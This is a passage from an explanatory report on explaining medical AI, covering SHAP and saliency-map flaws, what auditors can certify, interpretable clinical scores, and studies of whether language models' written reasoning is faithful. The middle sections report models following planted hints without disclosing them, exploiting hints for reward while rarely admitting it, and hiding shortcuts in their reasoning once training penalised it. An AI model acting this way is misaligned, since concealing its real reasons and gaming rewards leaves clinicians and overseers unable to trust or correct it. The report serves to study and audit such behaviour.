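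Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, explain this error by defining which inputs are relevant. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the output when held at the patient's values. Otherwise it is irrelevant. For this patient, the only such set contains just dialysis, so fever is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree with four inputs in which the only irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the three relevant inputs get −0.12 each.

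The researchers checked all 65,534 possible models that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer that isn't always the same. In 62% of the models, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one case. Each model has 16 possible cases, however, and the researchers' counts imply that this happened in at most about 10% of all cases. An irrelevant input ranked first in only 0.16% of cases. Most of these models are nothing like a clinical risk score, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a hospital's software would make this mistake.

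The SHAP numbers do correctly measure how each finding moves the expected score away from the average, but few doctors would guess that "fever: +5" means this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already cautioned against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

Later proofs extended the problem beyond four inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) covers yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) covers models that predict a quantity, including ones whose output cannot jump when an input changes slightly. The software also adds errors because it usually only estimates Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its rankings with exact ones for 3,200 cases from six small datasets. The software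 put every pair of inputs in the right order in only 113 cases.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Studies of medical images usually judge a heat map by whether it lights up where a radiologist sees disease. A common measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both the map's bright region and the radiologist's outline / area inside either

If the radiologist outlines 40 squares of a grid, the map highlights 60, and 20 squares are in both, the intersection over union (IoU) is 20/80, or 0.25. The hit rate is more lenient. It is the share of maps whose brightest point is inside the outline.

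Saporta and colleagues applied both measures to seven methods and ten conditions in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They also had other radiologists mark the same X-rays to see how well people agree. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small or complicated in shape, which fits the fact that Grad-CAM builds its maps from a coarse grid.

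*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight saliency-map methods on X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. It checked how well the maps overlapped with the abnormality, whether they changed when the network's weights were randomized, and whether they stayed similar after retraining the network or using a different design. Every method failed at least one of these checks. Networks trained specifically to locate the disease did so better than any of the maps.

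Overlap with an expert's markings mainly tests plausibility, because it compares the map with the disease rather than with what the network used. Suppose a network identifies collapsed lungs from the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the drain and might score badly, while an unfaithful map that traced the edge of the lung might score well and would reassure the radiologist about a network that could miss every patient not yet treated. A low score is also ambiguous, because the map may misrepresent what the network used or the network may be using the wrong part of the image.

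Overlap is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well the map directs a radiologist's eye to a lesion. But a hospital that wants a map for that purpose would do better to buy a network trained to locate lesions, and not to describe the network's output as an explanation.

To test whether a saliency map is faithful, researchers have to know what the network relies on. They can control this by making the images themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did so by adding extra objects to its images. A hospital could ask a vendor to add a small mark to every training X-ray that shows pneumonia, retrain the network until it depends on the mark, and check whether the maps highlight it. This would test the method on a network similar to the product, but it would not show that the map for any real patient is faithful.

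### Questions that attributions can answer

Some attributions are still useful despite these results. All the common methods recover how a linear model behaves. For more complicated models, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that plain gradients reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in an input, while SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing. But doctors and patients rarely ask about changes that small.

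A better baseline can help, but only if someone knows which one is better. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients usually did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with each input at its minimum. They saw no way to know this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. Stating the baseline is easier than finding the best one, and it makes the explanation clear enough to check. For example, someone can check the claim "her debt lowered her score by 35 points compared with applicants who barely passed", but not "debt: 35".

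Marques-Silva and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the fault lay in the quantity SHAP divides among the inputs, not in Shapley values themselves. Their replacement scores a group of inputs 1 if holding them at the patient's values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise, then applies the usual Shapley formula. Under this method, an irrelevant input can never get credit. In the dialysis example, dialysis gets 1 and fever gets 0.

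The guarantee is hard to keep for a large model because it requires showing that no possible patient breaks the rule. The software from this 2025 work checks only a sample of records, so its answers are exact for the sample but may be wrong for the model. On a range of standard datasets, its rankings had almost nothing in common with SHAP's. The work repairs the method, but the earlier criticism still holds.

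Another solution is to skip the attribution and query the model directly. To find out whether a score depends on an input, an auditor can vary it many times and watch the output. For a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate L, Bilodeau and colleagues worked out the chance of detecting that it matters:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the auditor varies the input, ε is the smallest change in output that she cares about, and n is the number of queries. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance, and she never raises a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows very quickly when she has to vary several inputs together. The estimate for ten pixels that might contain a watermark was about 20,000 queries. A computer can run that many, but not the number needed for whole images.

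Attributions are therefore most useful for finding things to test. If an attribution lists "antibiotics ordered" near the top, an auditor can remove the order from a few hundred records and see whether the scores fall. This test is worth doing even if the attribution is sometimes wrong. But if antibiotics never appear on the list, the auditor learns very little, because the order's influence may have been credited to another input, cancelled out or hidden.

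### What an auditor could certify

Suppose a hospital hires an auditor to check the explanations in its sepsis software. If the vendor gives her the model, its code and the settings of the explanation method, she could certify that:

- the software calculates the method it names, with the stated comparison group, and gives the same answer each time
- the explanations change when she randomises the model's weights
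- a counterfactual shown to a doctor is true
- changing a particular input moves the score by a stated amount in a stated share of the records she tested
- the model treats real records and slightly altered ones alike, with no hidden switch between them

She needs the code, or something close to it, to certify the last item. If she can only query the model, she can look for suspicious differences, but she might miss a well-made disguise. If she has only the vendor's screenshots, she can't certify any of the five items.

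Even with full access to a neural network, a reviewer could not certify that a list gives the main reasons for a score. The top-ranked inputs depend on the explanation method and the comparison group, and there is no accepted rule for choosing between them. This is a problem for laws that require the main reasons. A reviewer could confirm that the reason codes from a lender's scorecard are accurate by repeating the subtraction that produced them. With a neural network, she could confirm that each listed factor affects the applicant's score, but not that the four listed factors are the main ones.

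Post-hoc explanations can't establish that an input is harmless because its attribution is zero, or that a model doesn't discriminate because race never appears in its explanations. Testing those claims requires changing the inputs and comparing results for real groups of patients. Findings about one model can't be extended to a retrained version without repeating the tests.

A useful certificate would be narrow. It might state that, in version 4 of the model, deleting antibiotic orders from 2,000 of the hospital's own records lowered the score by more than 5 points in 31% of them. The safety committee could use this figure to decide whether the alerts come too late to be useful, and another auditor could repeat the test and get the same number.

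## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary sentences. If a doctor asks one why it flagged possible sepsis, she gets a fluent paragraph about blood pressure and lactate instead of a bar chart or heat map to interpret. Such a paragraph appears to satisfy many of the laws that require reasons, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested in some detail whether it does.

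### Reasons as generated text

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens and generates them one at a time, each based on the text before it. It generates its reasons in the same way as its answer, and nothing in this process guarantees that those reasons are what led to the answer. If the model first gives a diagnosis of sepsis, for example, that diagnosis becomes part of the text it continues from, so a good argument for sepsis is likely to follow, whatever led to the diagnosis.

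Reasons that a model writes before its answer are more promising. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they respond. The working can affect the answer because the answer depends on the text before it. But something in the prompt may also push the model towards an answer without appearing in the working.

Clinicians often can't read a language model's reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) note in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that the companies behind the leading models withhold the full reasoning trace, so users see only the final response.

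An auditor with access to the model can check SHAP values by recalculating them. There is no formula for recalculating a written explanation, so she has to test it by changing the model's input.

### Planting a hint

To test whether written reasons are faithful, researchers add a reason of their own. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer moves to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it:

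disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this hint-based approach in 2023. Some of their hints were patterns in where the correct answers appeared in example questions, and others were suggestions from a supposed expert. The hints systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

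In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so detail isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful. Training the models on whether their final answers were correct improved disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught the models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

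Those two models are old by now, and disclosure rates vary widely between models. Young ran the test on 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on what researchers count as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a small difference between two vendors' models would mean little.

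Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the response. Young's companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the response did, so a user who saw only the response would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases.

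### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these questions, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Claude mentioned the hint more often than ChatGPT but was no less likely to follow it.

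A second experiment tested whether the stated reasons affected the answer. Each model had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This is limited evidence of unfaithfulness because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could rely on a clue and still reach the same answer without it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can't detect steps that matter only in combination.

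Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a much larger test with 8,627 medical questions. They added one misleading sentence to each question, in two versions. One version was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. They tested two open models, R1-14B and OSS-120B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the response mentioned the added sentence, whether or not the model had followed it:

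| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive, and responses mentioned it less often. When GPT-5.4 didn't mention the assertion, it chose the wrong option 61% of the time. Multiplied by the share of responses that didn't mention the assertion, this means GPT-5.4 gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning it in roughly half of the subset.

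The working of the two open models was much more revealing and left out the misleading sentence in at most 19% of cases. A second language model that checked for signs of outside influence detected as many as 78% of the misled answers from the working, but at most 32% from the response.

These are exam questions with an artificial sentence added at the end. Real records are messier, but they do contain something similar. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it reads like established history. Suppose an earlier note wrongly says that a patient has sepsis. A model that reads her record might follow the note and then cite her pulse and blood pressure as its reasons. Her doctor would take the note and the model's answer as two independent opinions, even though the model had repeated the note's diagnosis. Antibiotic orders, an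 input to Epic's first sepsis model, caused a similar problem, but a faithful list of that model's inputs could have exposed it.

Who makes the assertion also matters. A wrong assertion from an authority raised GPT-5.4's chance of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, but the same assertion from a patient raised it by only 4. Giving little weight to patients' assertions protects against their bad guesses, but if the model also does this when patients are right, it could be a problem for a patient trying to correct her record.

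Disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, built a test from 1,804 medical questions and seven kinds of misleading hint, including false appeals to clinical guidelines. Their formula counts the answers that moved and whose reasoning mentioned the hint, but it averages over all hinted questions, including those where the answer didn't move. Imagine two models that each get 100 hinted questions:

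| | Answers that moved | Of these, hint mentioned | Share of moved answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9% |

Model B is safer and more open, but it scores much lower on the second measure. Ji and colleagues report resistance to hints separately, which reveals the difference. A hospital that saw only the disclosure score in a sales brochure could easily choose the wrong model.

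### Incomplete or false?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning is unfaithful when it omits a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option, and the reasons it then gives might be the actual steps it took from there to the answer. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than false.

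An experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad gives this view some support. They took 40 cases in which R1-14B had reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut the working off at various points, added the first part to the same question with the misleading sentence removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the misleading sentence contained fabricated evidence, the planted answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the working. When it was a bare assertion, this happened about 72% of the way through. The working therefore influenced the answer, but it didn't show the reader where that influence came from.

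For a doctor or patient, an incomplete explanation is little better in practice than a false one. If a diagnosis depends on a mistaken note, the patient needs to know about the note to correct it. An explanation that lists four true facts about her blood tests but omits the note would lead her to check the blood tests instead.

### What happens when training penalises the explanation

Training a model to write better explanations can make it leave out bad reasons more often, though developers might be tempted to try it when they notice such omissions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning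 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were not mentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were not mentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run that showed the drop was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medical software.

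The same could happen with rules that reward tidy explanations. Suppose a regulator reviews an insurer's explanations and objects whenever one mentions the cost of a treatment. The insurer's vendor could train its model until the objections stop. The model might learn to ignore cost, or it might learn to keep using cost without mentioning it. A reviewer who reads only the explanations couldn't tell which, because the training would have removed the mentions of cost that the reviewer relied on as evidence.

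None of the laws covered so far requires vendors to train models this way. But the EU AI Act requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, and the easiest way to show that an explanation is clear is to ask readers. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, ten laypeople rated all three models similarly favourably, while five physicians saw clear differences between them. The laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. The sample was small, but the results suggest that training on patients' ratings could make explanations easier to read and less informative.

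A regulator that wants a model to ignore cost should test the model's decisions directly, as an auditor would test antibiotic orders. The regulator can still read the model's explanations for clues, as long as vendors don't train their models on the results of that review.

### Citations as a different kind of support

A language model can also support an answer by citing a source. If it recommends a dose and links to a guideline, a doctor can check the dose against the guideline without knowing how the model works, or even whether it used the guideline to reach its answer. This fits the FDA's criterion that a professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation.

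A citation can justify a claim, but it doesn't explain how the model reached it. The model might have based a diagnosis on a mistaken note in the patient's record, then cited a guideline that happens to support it. The doctor would still have a good reason to act if the guideline supports the diagnosis for this patient. But even an accurate citation would mislead her if the model had picked the only one of five guidelines that agreed with the note.

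To check a citation properly, she has to confirm that the source exists, that it supports the claim, and that it applies to her patient. A guideline on fluids for sepsis could pass the first two checks and still be dangerous for the woman in Nevada, whose kidneys were failing.

Hospitals should also ask how a vendor measures citation accuracy. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims and cites sources for eight of them, but the sources support only six. The vendor could report 75% accuracy, because six of the eight citations support their claims. But a doctor relying on the whole answer has support for only 60% of its claims. A hospital can measure both figures by having clinicians check a random sample of answers against their sources. This doesn't require access to the model, so citations are much easier to audit than the model's stated reasons.

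Accurate citations don't protect against errors in the source. The fabricated claims in Linzmayer and Elhadad's test misled all three models, and a tool that retrieves a faulty document could repeat its error and cite it correctly, though the doctor could then read the document and judge it for herself. Citations are also little use when no guideline covers the case or the doctor has no time to open the link.

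### Tracing the computation inside a model

Some researchers examine the computation that produces a model's answer instead of the reasons the model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, this way. A single unit in such a network often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they graphed which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

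In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers changed a supposed step in the reasoning and the answer changed as predicted.

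"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how a model answered a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and upper abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features representing pre-eclampsia were active inside the model although it hadn't written the word, and suppressing them changed the symptom it suggested. Such a trace could show a doctor which diagnosis influenced the suggestion, even if the response didn't name one.

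However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and it doesn't explain how the model determines which earlier words to attend to.

*Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, a newer paper by Tan, Xue and colleagues, applied similar tools to medicine by tracing diagnoses in Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google. In a diabetes case, the model got the right answer mainly by linking symptoms directly to the disease, though some paths went through intermediate medical concepts, some of them wrong. After medical training, the model used more of the features that the researchers had labelled as correct reasoning. But they had labelled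 the features by hand from only 10 cases, and the trained model was right just 52% of the time on a diagnosis test. Their main advance was a practical method for adapting an existing substitute to the retrained model, using less than a thousandth of the resources needed to build a new one.

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* takes a coarser approach and maps where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. In the largest Llama model it examined, the first half of the layers processed most medical knowledge. This could help researchers decide where to look, but a doctor couldn't use it to learn why the model flagged possible sepsis in her patient.

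A routine clinical explanation would have to work for nearly every patient, within minutes, and without a specialist to label the features. Tracing can't yet reliably meet any of these requirements. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial model over the internet doesn't have. For now, tracing is more useful to developers investigating a suspicious pattern, such as a model repeatedly agreeing with earlier notes. They can trace a few cases to form a hypothesis about the cause, then test it on a much larger sample of records.

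## Models simple enough to read directly

Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, has two premises.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's first premise is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the black-box model it explains. If it matched the model everywhere, a hospital could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group a given patient is in.

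Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may describe the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's outputs, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

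The second premise is that an interpretable model is often as accurate. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages and test results. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

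If a simple model is equally accurate, a black box has only disadvantages. COMPAS doesn't count the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see this can't adjust for it sensibly. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

The first premise is close to true by definition, but it isn't enough to support Rudin's conclusion. An explanation can leave a lot out and still be useful. For example, a counterfactual can help a patient check her record for errors. And if the interpretable model missed more cases of sepsis, a hospital might reasonably prefer the black box. Rudin's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about accuracy.

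### A score with six lines

The 2HELPS2B score estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure while staff monitor her brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built it from 5,427 recordings. Rudin was one of the team. A doctor adds up these points:

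| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
| Sporadic discharges of the kind seen in epilepsy | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

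A patient with an earlier seizure and periodic discharges on one side scores 2, which means a risk of 27%. The published risks fit the logistic regression formula, with whole numbers as weights and a baseline of −3:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 3))

The score looks like something a doctor might have written on a card, but software chose both the findings and the points. It considered whole numbers from −10 to 10 and looked for the set that minimised:

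prediction error + λ × number of findings used

A larger λ gives a shorter score, because each extra line has to improve the predictions more to be included. This search is hard to do by hand. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a different score by adding, removing and rounding variables.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested it on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

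| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The predictions are slightly too low for scores of 1 and above, but good enough to help decide how long to monitor someone. A patient who scores 0 after the first hour needs no further monitoring. The researchers recommend at least 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 for a score of 2 or more.

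### Curves instead of points

A points score treats everyone above a cut-off alike. A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves, so that risk can rise slowly with age up to 65 and quickly after that:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, b is the baseline, and each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution to the risk. A doctor can look at the curves one at a time, because the model only adds them up. Developers can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, and people can read each term as a small heat map. Such a term can capture, for example, the extra risk in the invented sepsis score when low blood pressure and raised lactate occur together.

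In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model of this kind on records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. The model had 46 curves and 10 pairs. If the baseline is −2.2, the starting risk is 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else contributes zero, the total for a patient with both is −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of 30%.

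Reading the curves also revealed a quirk in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120, which led the researchers to discover that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered normal rates as 0. A hospital that entered a pulse of 80 would have received a prediction based on a part of the curve with no data behind it.

### The model that thought asthma was protective

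These pneumonia records came from a 1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that another team on the project was training a model made of readable rules. One rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that patients with both usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

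The model had therefore learned the risk of dying for patients who got this care, but the researchers wanted to use the model to decide who should get it. A patient with asthma who was sent home because of the model's prediction would have lost the treatment that made her risk look low.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to fix that, such as removing the asthma input and retraining. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing the weight.

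Two decades later, the additive model learned the asthma pattern again. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the average prediction. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause.

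Neither repair shows how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. Deleting the term gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient without it, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous. A doctor who redraws the term has to estimate the danger, because the records contain few untreated patients. Either edit would probably also make the model perform slightly worse in testing, because the test patients with asthma got the same intensive care. A hospital that judged models only by their AUC on old records would therefore tend to choose the unrepaired one.

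### Accuracy on clinical tables

Direct comparisons on the same patients mostly support Rudin's second premise. The table gives AUCs for three tasks. The seizure figures come from Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt 2HELPS2B from a larger database:

| Task | Interpretable model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 (additive with pairs) | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
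| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.783 (additive with pairs) | 0.784 (boosted trees) |
| Seizure during monitoring | 0.83 (2HELPS2B) | 0.85 (neural network) |

The seizure score loses a little accuracy by being short enough to add up at the bedside. The loss may not matter much in practice, since 97% of the patients whom either model classified as low-risk had no seizure.

These results are less conclusive than they look. For pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues used the dataset where the neural network had originally led by only about 0.02, so they didn't show that an additive model would have closed the 0.09 gap on the other dataset. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to hold in mind. A doctor can read the few terms that matter most for one patient, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year, but the model is still much less readable than a six-line score.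 2HELPS2B starts from patterns that trained specialists have already recognised in the EEG, and recognising them is the hardest part to put into a formula.

The broadest evidence comes from *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 clinical studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning performed better, by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from flawed comparisons.

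The review doesn't quite test Rudin's claim. The most common machine learning method was the classification tree, which people can often read. The studies were also small, with a median of 1,250 patients, and complex models usually need more data than that to outperform simple ones. With almost 200,000 training patients, plain logistic regression did worse than boosted trees on readmissions, at 0.752, and an additive model was needed to match them.

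Newer models have also raised the standard that readable models have to meet. TabPFN, whose second version appeared in January 2025, is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives it a table of past patients, and it predicts the outcome for a new patient without further training. On standard benchmark tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on average. It is even harder to read than an ordinary network, because each prediction depends on the whole table of past patients as well as the weights. Its average lead on benchmarks doesn't mean it would beat a good additive model at predicting sepsis in a particular hospital, but Christodoulou and colleagues' review can't rule out that it would.

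Rudin suggests two rules that would make developers compare black boxes with interpretable models. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This rule is easier to enforce, since a regulator would only have to check that the comparison was fair. In the EU, the comparison could go in the technical documentation, where providers of high-risk systems must already justify their main design choices.

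Vendors have little reason to volunteer this comparison, because a hospital can copy a six-line score from a journal for free. Rudin sees policy as the only solution to that problem.

### Images and free text

A scorecard for X-rays would have to give points to individual pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in image analysis, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into the network itself.

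Her main example is a network with a layer of prototypes, which are small parts of training images that the network has selected as typical of a class. To classify a photograph of a bird, it compares parts of the photograph with a typical sparrow's head, a typical throat and so on, then adds up the similarities:

score for a class = Σ weight × similarity between part of the image and prototype

The user sees the matched parts side by side. These matches are part of the calculation that produced the answer, unlike a post-hoc saliency map. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But a deep network still calculates the similarities. A radiologist can see that the network matched a shadow to the edge of an earlier tumour, but not whether the match was based on the shape, the brightness or something about the scanner.

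Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives a qualified defence of interpretable models in medicine. He separates a strong version of this approach, which allows only models like regressions and decision trees, from a moderate one that combines deep learning with interpretable parts. He doubts the strong version can work where deep learning performs extremely well, as it does on many medical images, and is more hopeful about the moderate one.

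Grote's main case is a prototype network for mammograms, trained partly on outlines that radiologists had drawn around lesions. Radiologists reached an AUC of 0.91 at recognising malignant lesions, and the network scored about seven points lower. Grote considers it unclear how the prototype network compares with an unrestricted one and whether it reduces doctors' errors. He also asks whether it matters if developers build a heat map into a network's last layers or add it afterwards. If it doesn't, some of the doubts about post-hoc explanations also apply to the moderate version.

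Grote makes a good case that black boxes' higher scores on images can be misleading. Some networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy relied on text markers, image edges and the position of patients' shoulders. A constrained model might do worse on a benchmark but work more reliably at another hospital. Grote would choose the more stable model, though he admits that this is partly a value judgement and that better black boxes could weaken his case.

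Free text has a similar problem. A model that gives points for words would treat "no sign of infection" much like "sign of infection". Developers can get around this by first having a language model turn the notes into a table, with a column for suspected infection, for example. They then apply a readable score to the table. The doctor can check the score by hand, but any mistake the language model made in reading the notes would carry over into the score.

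### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Readable weights can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose a hospital records blood pressure twice, with a cuff and with a sensor in an artery, and the readings always agree. These three formulas then give every patient the same result:

- 4 × cuff
- 2 × cuff + 2 × sensor
- 10 × cuff − 6 × sensor

Someone reading the third would conclude that a higher sensor reading lowers the result. Real inputs are rarely identical, but Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining can change the curves of the remaining inputs that are correlated with it. If the hospital deleted asthma and retrained the model, the repair might be incomplete because related inputs such as wheezing could take over part of asthma's effect.

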